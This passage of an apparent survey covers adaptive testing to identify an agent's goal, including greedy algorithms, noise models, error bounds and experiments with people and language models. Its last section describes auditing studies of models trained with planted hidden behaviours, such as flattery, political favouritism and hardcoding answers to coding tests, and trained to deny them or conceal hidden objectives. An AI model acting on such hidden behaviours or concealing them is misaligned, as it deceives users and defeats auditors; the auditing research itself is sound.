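| Golovin and Krause, 2017 | 2,195 | False |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | 229 | Proved |
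| Al-Thani and colleagues | 593 | Proved |

EC² is therefore now guaranteed to have an average cost of at most 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)) times the best possible, whatever the individual tests cost. If all tests cost the same, the bound from Esfandiari and colleagues also holds, and in this example it is lower unless there are more than about 10¹⁷ tests to choose from. The counterexample from Harris and Nagarajan does not involve identifying a class, so the original ratio of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 may still hold for EC², but it has no proof.

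In practice the greedy rule can do far better than any of these bounds. Al-Thani and colleagues ran it on a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms to identify the toxin itself. They filled in missing entries at random, removed duplicates and kept 15 randomly chosen symptoms, which left 207 to 274 toxins. The average number of tests was never more than 4% above a lower bound, while their theorem allows a factor of about 26. With all the symptoms available, the excess was at most 0.03%.

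Esfandiari and colleagues also considered a tester who can run many tests at once, for example on copies of the same agent. Their method chooses tests in batches, so the tester doesn't have to wait for each response before choosing the next test. It keeps the logarithmic guarantee, and the number of batches grows only as the product of two logarithms.

### Class verdicts from noisy responses

EC² removes an edge when a response rules out one of its goals, but a noisy response doesn't rule out any goal. Golovin and colleagues handle noise by listing a separate copy of each goal for every pattern of errors and putting all copies of the same goal in one class. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) keeps one copy of each goal and reduces the weights of its edges instead.

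They assume persistent noise, with errors on different tests independent given the agent's goal. The responses can still be correlated within a class. Suppose C and D are the two unacceptable types, and the tester runs Test 3 and a test with C alone on the left. An unacceptable agent that goes left on one will probably go left on the other, since both responses depend on whether it wants C or D. A method that treats the responses as independent given only the class would count some of the evidence twice.

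The natural way to adapt EC² is to multiply each goal's probability by the probability of the observed response under that goal, and to choose the test expected to reduce the total edge weight most. Chen and colleagues show that this method can favour a useless test. Suppose three goals have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and only the third is unacceptable. The total edge weight is 0.24. One test has two equally likely responses whatever the goal, and the other reveals with certainty whether the first goal is true.

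The coin flip halves each goal's term, so it reduces every edge to a quarter of its weight and scores 0.18. The informative test scores only 0.112. The weights fall after the coin flip because each result had only a 50% chance, even though the result gives no information about the goal.

Chen and colleagues fixed this with a rule called ECED (equivalence class edge discounting). Each goal gets a discount factor, which is the probability of the observed response under that goal divided by the probability of the most likely response under that goal. If the observed response was the most likely one, the factor is 1. If the opposite response was the most likely one and errors occur one time in ten, the factor is 1/9. The discount on an edge is 1 minus the product of its two goals' factors. ECED then subtracts a correction so that any uninformative test scores zero.

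In the example with three goals, the coin flip now scores 0 and the informative test still scores 0.112. In the restricted version with H unacceptable and 10% errors, showing H scores 0.097 and showing any other type scores 0.032, so the tester still starts with H. The discount affects only the choice of test, and the tester still updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each response.

The guarantee for ECED makes allowances on both sides of the comparison. It covers tests with two responses whose error rate does not depend on the goal. Suppose the tester accepts an average probability δ of a wrong verdict. Let k be the worst-case number of tests that the best procedure needs to reach a stricter limit, of order

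δ / (log n · log(1/δ))²,

where n is the number of goals. ECED then reaches δ within a number of tests of order

(k/c) (log(kn/δ) · log(n/δ))².

Here c is the smallest value of (1 − 2ε)² over the available tests, where ε is a test's error rate. It is 1 without noise and 0.64 at a 10% error rate, and it falls towards zero as the error rate approaches 50%.

The bound allows ECED to run more tests and make more mistakes than the procedure it is compared with. With 1,000 goals and δ = 1%, and ignoring constants, the other procedure must keep its error rate to about 0.001%. If it needs 10 tests to do that, the bound allows ECED nearly 400,000. The bound shows how the number of tests grows, but it doesn't help in deciding how many to plan for. It also gives no guarantee if the available tests are too noisy for any procedure to reach the stricter error limit.

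The bound is so loose partly because the probability of a wrong verdict is not adaptive submodular. A test may leave this probability unchanged and still make later tests more useful. Chen and colleagues therefore track progress with a different quantity, built from the entropy of the verdict and of the pairs of goals on each edge. They show that a test with a high ECED score reduces this quantity, and that a low enough value means few errors. Each of these two steps adds logarithmic factors to the bound.

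In simulations of learning a person's preferences from pairwise comparisons, where the preferences fell into 20 classes, ECED made fewer errors over 1,000 random trials than either the simple Bayesian version of EC² or the rule based on information about the class. When responses were nearly certain, about 12 comparisons were enough to eliminate errors. On a second task, the simple Bayesian version did about as well as ECED, so its weakness with noisy tests does not always matter.

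## Errors that recur whenever the same test is repeated

A deterministic agent that misreads a situation misreads it the same way every time, so its errors are persistent. *Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* (Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott, 2009) gives the example of a poisoning victim who will not report a symptom that has not yet appeared, however often the doctor asks.

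If a tester in the free version has only Tests 1 to 3, and each has a 10% chance of misleading the agent, the tester still names the wrong goal 27% of the time after running each test a thousand times.

### Comparing repeats with variants

To find out which kind of error an agent makes, the tester can run several layouts twice, then once more with the contents of the two rooms swapped. A layout and its swapped version divide the goals in the same way, so an agent that makes no errors follows the same group of types in both. The tester can count how often the agent does this without knowing its goal. The table assumes that the agent errs 10% of the time overall and that its errors in the two versions are unrelated.

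| Source of the errors | Agreement between two runs of one layout | Agreement between a layout and its swapped version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance on every run | 82% | 82% |
| One layout in ten always misleads the agent | 100% | 82% |
| One layout in five makes the agent choose at random on every run | 90% | 82% |

Two runs of a layout with error rate e disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). After averaging over the layouts, the gap between the two columns is twice the variance of e, so it is zero if every layout has the same error rate. Twenty-four layouts are enough for a first look, because if errors occurred at random on every run, there would be less than a 1% chance that all 24 repeats matched their first runs.

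The same kind of comparison shows that most of the variation in the robot scores described in the first section was persistent. Full agreement in both columns is harder to interpret, because the agent may make no errors or may make the same error in both versions.

### How many different tests the free version offers

Of the 127 ways to split eight types between two rooms, 35 put four types in each. Any two types are in different rooms in 20 of these 35 even splits. Suppose the tester runs each of the 35 once and picks the goal that the fewest responses contradict. Another goal can tie with the true one only if the agent errs on at least 10 of the 20 splits that separate them, so the tester still identifies the true goal despite any nine errors. In general, if every two goals differ on at least d tests, the tester can tolerate (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

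If each split misleads the agent with probability 10%, independently of the others, a tester who uses all 35 splits has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the wrong goal. With only the seven even splits from the section on independent noise, the chance is 11%. Swapping the rooms gives another 35 layouts. If their errors are unrelated to those in the originals, the tester can still identify the goal despite up to 19 errors in 70 tests.

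The restricted version, which shows each type once, can't tolerate even one error. If the agent stays out of the room in all eight tests, it may want any one of the eight types and have overlooked it the only time it was there. If each type is shown a second time, in the other room, any two goals lead to different behaviour in four tests rather than two, which is enough to tolerate one error.

### Turning each goal into a class of noisy copies

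Golovin and colleagues reduce the noisy problem to a noiseless one by replacing each goal with a class of *noisy copies*, one for each permitted pattern of errors.

In the simplest case, the agent errs on exactly one test, which is equally likely to be any of the n tests. Each goal then has n copies, one for each test the agent could get wrong, and they share the goal's prior probability equally. The method works if every two goals differ on at least three tests, because one error under each goal can remove at most two of the differences. Two differences are not enough, because in the restricted version "wants A but overlooked A" and "wants B but overlooked B" predict the same eight responses. If the agent may also make no error, each goal needs one more copy, and a single difference also becomes too few.

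Six tests satisfy this condition in the free version. They are Tests 1 to 3 and the three splits that put ABGH, ACFH and ADEH on the left. Suppose the agent wants A but misreads Test 1 and goes right, then goes left in the other five. The responses contradict the goals this many times:

| Goal | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictions | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

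Only A fits with at most one error. With Tests 1 to 3 alone, the tester would have named E.

Five tests are too few to identify one of eight goals if the agent may err once. Each goal would need six response patterns, one without errors and five with one error each. Eight goals would therefore need 48 patterns, but five tests with two possible responses each have only 32. By the same count, a million goals need at least 25 tests, compared with 20 when the agent never errs. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) cites Pelc's proof that 25 are enough, even if an opponent chooses when to give the false answer.

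### How fast the copies multiply

If the agent may err on up to e of n tests, the number of copies of each goal is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, e). For the 35 even splits, the numbers are:

| Most errors allowed | Copies of each goal | Copies of all eight goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 36 | 288 |
| 2 | 631 | 5,048 |
| 3 | 7,176 | 57,408 |
| 5 | 384,168 | about 3.1 million |
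| 9 | about 103 million | about 823 million |

Bellala and colleagues avoid listing every copy of a goal by counting the responses that have contradicted it. If that count is j and n′ tests that could go wrong remain, then C(n′, 0) + … + C(n′, e − j) copies of the goal survive. A greedy rule needs only these sums to choose the next test.

The experiments used 131 toxic chemicals with 79 possible symptoms and allowed at most two wrong answers. A greedy rule that took account of the classes needed far fewer questions than generalized binary search, which also tries to work out where the errors are. The two rules did equally well when no question could go wrong or when every question could. The tester knew in advance which questions were prone to error.

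The guarantees get worse as the number of copies grows, because they depend on the probability of the least likely copy. EC², the rule that cuts edges between classes, has a proven ratio of 21 for eight equally likely goals and 168 for their 823 million copies, if the copies are also equally likely. Golovin and Krause attributed a squared-logarithmic ratio to the first methods for persistent noise, but that claim relied on the general theorem that Harris and Nagarajan later refuted.

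### When the tester knows which responses are uncertain

Jia and colleagues study a response table whose entries are "left", "right" or "coin flip". The tester knows where the coin flips are but not how they will land. Each coin is flipped only once, so repeating the test gives the same result. A response of "left" rules out the goals whose entry is "right", but never a goal whose entry is "coin flip".

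The tester can identify the agent's goal with certainty if every two goals have at least one test on which both entries are certain and different. Suppose a pillar hides A's shelf in Test 1, so an agent that wants A picks a room at random and chooses the same room whenever the test is repeated. Tests 1 to 3 no longer meet the condition, because only Test 1 separated A from E. Adding a test with ABGH on the left restores it. This new test and Tests 2 and 3 identify all eight goals without Test 1, so three tests are still enough. Each pair of goals needs only one reliable difference here, whereas it needed three when an error could occur in an unknown place.

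With N goals, Jia and colleagues can guarantee an average number of tests within a factor of order

min(c, r) + log N

of the best possible. Here c is the largest number of coin flips for any one goal, and r is the largest number for any one test. If either is at most of order log N, the ratio has the same order as without noise.

The two terms in the minimum come from two greedy algorithms. The first works with noisy copies of the goals. A goal with c coin flips has 2^c copies, so there are at most N · 2^c copies in total, and the logarithm of that number is of order c + log N. The algorithm tracks how many copies of each goal remain. It halves a goal's count whenever it runs a test that is a coin flip for that goal, and sets the count to zero when a response contradicts a deterministic entry.

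The second algorithm counts the original goals. Suppose S goals remain and the agent gives the response that fewer of them predict with certainty. At most half of the goals whose entries are certain survive, along with at most r goals whose entries are coin flips, so at most (S + r)/2 goals remain. About log₂ N such responses reduce the list to roughly r goals, and each later response of this kind removes at least one more. This gives the term r + log N.

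### When most entries are coin flips

Suppose the tester in the two-room example puts one type in each room, and an agent that finds neither type it wants picks a room at random but makes the same choice whenever that layout is repeated. The agent's choice is certain if its goal is one of the two types present, and equally likely to be either room if its goal is one of the other six. If it enters the room with A rather than the one with B, the tester can eliminate only B. The tester therefore needs exactly seven tests, each pairing the type that survived the previous test with one not yet tested. If the agent stayed out when it found neither type, four tests would be enough.

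More generally, if at most Nᵃ goals make any given response to a test certain, where a is between 0 and 1, then each test can eliminate at most Nᵃ goals. Eliminating N − 1 rivals therefore takes at least on the order of N^(1−a) tests. For 10,000 goals and a = 1/2, that is at least 100 tests, while counting responses gives a lower bound of only 14.

The high minimum makes it easier to come close to the best procedure. Jia and colleagues' hybrid algorithm works as follows:

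1. Run the test with the most certain entries among the remaining goals, and eliminate the goals that the response contradicts.
2. Before test number 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, draw up a short list of about 2Nᵃ goals whose entries have included the fewest coin flips so far.
3. Check whether the true goal is on the short list. If it is, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

If the true goal's entry is a coin flip, the test chosen greedily in step 1 eliminates on average at least half as many rivals as any other test would. The greedy choice may work badly for a goal that has had few coin flips, but the short list includes such goals.

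To check the short list, the tester compares its goals in pairs, using tests for which both goals give a certain response, until one suspect is left. The tester then runs about 4 log₂ N tests for which the suspect's response is certain. If the true goal is a different one whose responses are coin flips on at least half of these tests, it will match the suspect on all of them with probability at most 1/N². The tester uses one further test for each other surviving rival to separate it from the suspect.

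If a is at most 1/2, the checks add few tests compared with the N^(1−a) that any procedure needs, and the average total is within a factor of order log N of the best possible. The answer is wrong with probability up to 1/N. Jia and colleagues suggest reducing this probability by repeating the whole procedure and taking a majority vote. With persistent errors, however, a second run can help only if it uses different tests.

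### Toxic chemicals and linear classifiers

For their experiments, Jia and colleagues used WISER, a database of toxic chemicals that lists each symptom as present, absent or unknown. They treated "unknown" as a coin flip and removed chemicals until every remaining pair had a reliable difference, which left 255 chemicals and 78 tests. They also generated 100 random points in a square 2,000 units wide, and 234 lines that divide the square. The task was to identify one of the lines by asking which side of it the points were on. For points within a set distance of the line, the answer was a coin flip. The table gives the average number of tests under a uniform prior.

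| Procedure | Chemicals | Lines, no coin flips | Lines, coin flips within 30 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy floor | 7.99 | 7.87 | 7.87 |
| Greedy, counting original goals | 8.36 | 7.91 | 8.00 |
| Greedy, counting copies | 9.71 | 7.91 | 8.73 |
| Fixed order | 11.57 | 9.73 | 10.20 |
| Fixed order, skipping uninformative tests | 9.15 | 8.62 | 8.80 |

The best procedure was within 5% of the floor for the chemicals and within 2% for the lines. With a strongly skewed prior, the best procedure was 18% above the floor. A better proven ratio did not mean fewer tests. For the chemicals, c is 45 and r is 245, so the algorithm that counts copies has the better guarantee, but it needed 1.35 more tests on average.

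In the full database of 414 chemicals, some pairs cannot be reliably told apart. The tester can then stop when this is true of every pair that remains. This took 11.8 tests on average, compared with 21.3 when the tests followed a fixed order. The guarantee for this stopping rule has an extra term, which is the largest number of other goals that cannot be reliably told apart from a single goal.

These results depend on giving each unknown symptom an even chance of being present. For a real chemical, "unknown" may only mean that nobody has recorded whether the symptom occurs, and it could occur almost always or almost never.

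### Certainty or a small error allowance

If every response might be wrong, the tester cannot tell any two goals apart with certainty and has to accept an error allowance δ, as Chen and colleagues do. Under persistent noise, more trials cannot reduce δ below a minimum set by the available tests, such as the 27% for Tests 1 to 3. The tester can calculate this minimum from the response table before running any tests.

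Golovin and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no value for δ. The tester stops once the remaining tests could not change the decision, as when an election is called because the lead exceeds the number of uncounted votes. Of the 35 even splits, 20 separate A from B, so A is certain to finish ahead of B once the agent has sided with A on 11 of them. The answer may still be wrong, but the remaining tests would not correct it.

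### Errors with a common cause

The guarantees in Jia et al. and Chen et al. assume that errors on different tests are independent given the true goal. They therefore don't cover errors with a shared cause, such as a pillar that stands in the same place in every layout or a word that a language model misunderstands in every paraphrase.

Suppose one agent in ten confuses left and right and goes to the wrong room every time. Each test then has a 10% error rate. If the errors were independent, running all 35 even splits would reduce the risk of a wrong answer to below 1 in 10,000. Here the risk stays at 10%, because a confused agent gets all 35 wrong. Swapping the rooms doesn't reveal the problem, since the agent makes the same mistake in both versions.

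The method of noisy copies can handle errors with a common cause, because the tester may list any pattern of errors. Here each goal needs only two copies, one for a normal agent and one for a confused agent. The 16 copies behave like the seekers and avoiders of the last section. Tests 1 to 3, plus a test with all eight types on the left, identify the type with certainty if the tester has listed the confused agents.

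## Experiments with people, reward learners and language models

The bounds in the earlier sections give the number of tests a tester needs. Most experiments instead fix the number of tests, or set some other limit, and measure how often the answer is right. A bound is useful for judging such an experiment only if the tester had a list of candidate goals and knew roughly how an agent with each goal would respond.

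### Four theories of risky choice

Golovin and colleagues, who devised the EC² rule for identifying classes of goals, also used adaptive tests to find out which of four theories describes how people choose between gambles. Under expected value, people pick the gamble with the highest average payoff. Under prospect theory, they weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. Under the mean-variance-skewness theory, they consider the average payoff and also how spread out and lopsided the payoffs are. Under constant relative risk aversion, each extra dollar matters less the more they have. Each test offered a choice between two gambles, each of which could win $10, lose $10 or pay nothing.

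A noisy choice never rules out a theory, and listing every possible pattern of errors is impractical. Golovin and colleagues therefore used EffECXtive, a fast approximation to EC². It picks the test with the largest expected increase in the sum of the theories' squared probabilities. That sum is 1/4 when all four theories are equally likely and 1 when the tester is certain of one. A test whose result is a coin flip under every theory scores zero because it leaves the sum unchanged.

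They first compared EffECXtive with five other ways of choosing tests on 1,000 simulated people, whose choices followed the logistic rule. EffECXtive identified the right theory most often, followed by choosing the most informative test and then by choosing at random. Generalized binary search, uncertainty sampling and picking the test that most improves the best guess all did worse than random choice. Uncertainty sampling runs the test whose result is hardest to predict. When the two gambles have about the same value under every theory, the result is hard to predict but doesn't help identify the right theory.

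In a second simulation, the theories' parameters could take several values, which gave 58 candidates in four classes. EffECXtive and the information rule again beat random choice, but this time the information rule did slightly better than EffECXtive.

The real experiment had 11 subjects, who each took 30 tests chosen by EffECXtive and received the payoff from one of them. Expected value best described seven subjects, prospect theory two, and the other two theories one each. The subject assigned to mean-variance-skewness chose gambles in the last few tests that were plainly worse than the alternative, and carelessness could also explain those choices. Golovin and colleagues call the results preliminary because the sample was small.

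The formula ln(1/δ)/D gives an idea of whether 30 tests is a sensible number. Suppose the first gamble has a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 40% chance of losing $10, while the second has a 10% chance of each. The table uses the parameters from the first simulation and assumes that expected value is the true theory. (The published formula for constant relative risk aversion does not cover losses, so the table omits it.)

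| Theory | Value of first gamble | Value of second gamble | Chance of choosing the first | Tests to rule the theory out at δ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 1.00 | 0.00 | 73% | – |
| Prospect theory | −3.06 | −1.15 | 13% | 5 |
| Mean-variance-skewness | −1.61 | −1.12 | 38% | 18 |

If people are as erratic as the simulation assumed, 30 tests is a reasonable but not generous number. The experiment can't show whether fewer would have been enough, because the number was fixed and nobody knows which theory, if any, each subject followed.

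### A million reward functions and twenty queries

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a much longer list. In its example, Alice is designing an agent that books flights. She dislikes night flights but forgets to tell the agent, because the best flight in the training examples happens to leave during the day. Booking that flight would reveal nothing about this preference, so the tester asks her to choose between reward functions that lead to worse bookings, such as a $6 night flight and an $8 daytime one.

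The experiments used a simulated Alice and a list of a million equally likely reward functions, each assigning weights to 20 features. Her probability of choosing an option was proportional to the exponential of its value to her, which for two options is the logistic rule. The tester chose each of 20 queries to yield as much information as possible about her true reward function.

With five options per query, choosing queries in this way worked much better than picking them at random. The advantage grew over time, since a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty left near the end. Adding options to a query greedily, one at a time, did as well as taking the best of 10,000 random queries. Mindermann and colleagues report that their method often recovered the true reward function completely.

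By the counting bound, identifying one of a million candidates takes at least nine queries with five possible answers each, even if Alice never errs, so 20 is only a little over twice the minimum. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured how well an agent performed in new environments after each query, not how many queries it took to reach a chosen error allowance. Alice's errors also followed exactly the model the tester assumed. Mindermann and colleagues expect real designers to find large queries harder to answer. They also note that no number of queries can reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment.

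### Teachers who make mistakes

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that can choose whom to ask. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student without knowing how relevant three types of paper are to the student's work. At each step, it chooses either to recommend a conference or to ask one of three professors which of two randomly drawn types is more relevant.

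The professors follow the logistic rule, and the scaled gap is the difference in relevance multiplied by the professor's "rationality", which is 0, 0.01 or 50. If the types have relevance scores of 8, 5 and 1, the professor with rationality 0 chooses at random, the one with 0.01 prefers the best type to the worst 51.7% of the time, and the one with 50 practically always prefers the more relevant type.

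Freedman and colleagues ran each method 25 times for 1,000 steps on 20 such problems. Active teacher selection earned the highest reward and gave the most accurate relevance scores. The competing methods explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. When the program could choose when to ask but the professor was picked at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

The competing methods, however, estimated the scores from the second professor, whose answers are close to random. Some of the advantage of active selection may therefore come from having a better teacher rather than better timing.

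Freedman and colleagues point out that a noisy teacher can sometimes be more informative than an accurate one, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two items are. The third professor would give the same answers whether the best type scored 8 or 6. The second professor's answers could distinguish the two cases by comparing the best type with the type that scores 5, but by the inverse-square law this would take about 92,000 answers at δ = 1%. With a professor whose rationality is 0.7, it would take about 34. Noise therefore helps only when the teacher's errors are neither very rare nor almost random.

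The paper also states bounds on the number of queries, but they don't help in deciding how many queries to make, because the upper bound falls as the required confidence rises and is zero for a teacher who never makes mistakes.

Kong and Yang (2023) prove a more useful bound in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*. In their model, a person labels actions as good or bad, and the probability of a correct label is always more than 1/2 + Δ, where Δ is the *margin*. If the labels depend on d adjustable weights, the learner needs on the order of d²/Δ² labels for each step of the task, up to logarithmic factors. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is or how close to optimal the final behaviour must be.

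The learner first explores the environment without any rewards. It then selects questions about the actions on which the candidate reward functions could still differ most, given the questions already selected. It selects every question before seeing any answer, so the batch is fixed rather than adaptive.

In simulations, the learner needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best possible policy, compared with about 200 when it did not choose its questions. With the number of labels fixed, raising the margin from 0.02 to 0.05 and then to 0.1 lowered the average error from 0.05 to 0.02 and then to 0.005.

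The factor 1/Δ² is the inverse-square law again, but the simulated learner needed far fewer labels than it would suggest. At a margin of 0.05, the learner came within 0.01 of the best policy with about 150 labels. If every label had been correct only 55% of the time, 150 labels would have carried about one bit of information, barely enough to choose between two reward functions. Either most labels were much more reliable than the margin requires, or finding a good policy took very little information about the reward. The bound also contains an unstated constant, so the simulations support its general shape but don't test its size.

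### Language models as agents and as observers

Two studies from 2026 examine language models and goals, but in neither of them did a tester choose tests adaptively.

Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square, and measured what share of its moves were optimal. They generated 300 grids, covering five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each. On average, 97% of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

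The study had no list of rival goals, so no bound applies to it as a whole, but one part comes close to a test between two candidates. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If an agent interested only in the goal square would take each route half the time, each run gives 0.061 nats of evidence that the model is also drawn to keys, and reaching δ = 1% takes about 75 runs. They ran 100 with the key and 100 without, which is about the right number for this question.

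They also trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. A response table based on the real grid would count those moves as evidence against the goal, although they may only reflect errors in the model's representation of where things were.

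*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the observers. Each model received a list of candidate goals and a random selection of a simulated agent's actions, then named one or more goals as most likely. The lists averaged between 2 and 20 goals, depending on the type of problem, and the actions contained no errors. The study compared the models with a conventional program that counts *landmarks*, the actions that any plan for a given goal must include. The table shows how often the true goal was among those named.

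| Observer | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B did well on little evidence partly by naming several possible goals. Given 10% of the actions, it named 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark program named 1.3.

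All the actions come from one run in one situation, so however many are seen, they count as a single test with a very large number of possible responses, for which the counting bound is one. GPT-4o's result is more relevant to a tester, because it did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Every bound on the number of tests assumes that the tester draws the right conclusions from the responses, and more tests won't help an automated tester that can't do that.

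*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does not use a fixed list of goals. An assistant talks with a simulated user for up to 30 rounds, adding and removing possible goals as it goes. The bounds in terms of N do not apply because N keeps changing.

### Models with planted behaviours

It is easier to check whether tests correctly identify a model's behaviour when someone has deliberately trained that behaviour into it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of training it in and two ways of training the model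 not to admit to it.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target until it had itself written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses in its own words. An audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each target and each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest of the four versions to 22.2% for the hardest.

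These rates are weak evidence of how hard it is to choose from a list, because the investigator had to think of the possibilities itself. Someone who was given the 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without running any tests. Sheshadri and colleagues also conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. One target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads internal activations showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

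A list would help most with behaviours that appear only in special situations. In ordinary conversation, the investigator rarely discovered the target's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Another tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation, and the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. A tester with the list would have known from the start to pose as an Anthropic employee.

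If each behaviour appeared only in its own situation, the response table would look like the restricted version of the two-room example. Identifying one of fourteen behaviours would then take up to 13 tests, plus repetitions to deal with noise. The published results can't be compared with this figure, because the investigator had no list and its budget was set in tokens, which don't correspond to a fixed number of prompts.

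Two other studies gave the auditor a much narrower question. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an auditor sees a single exchange and is told beforehand what kind of secret to look for, such as whether the model believes the user to be male or female. With two candidates, the counting bound is one test, so the auditor has the minimum. Supplying the first words of the model's answer and having the model write as the user both worked very well for this secret. A tester could use the success rates to fill in a response table, since they measure how reliable a single test is, but they don't give the number of tests needed.

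*Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses eight two-option questions about hidden objectives, honesty, compliance and harm to decide whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective given in its prompt. Eight answers would be enough to decide between two possibilities if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. But a model concealing an objective may answer all eight falsely. These errors would have a common cause, like those of the agent that confuses left and right, so asking more questions of the same kind would hardly help.

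None of these studies measures query complexity on a trained language model. Doing so would require a fixed list of goals and a count of the tests needed to identify the right one at a chosen error allowance. In the closest experiment, Hwang and Seok trained image classifiers to follow a given response table and then identified them in the predicted number of tests. Since the AuditBench models are public, a similar experiment on language models would mainly require giving the investigator the 14 behaviours and counting its prompts.
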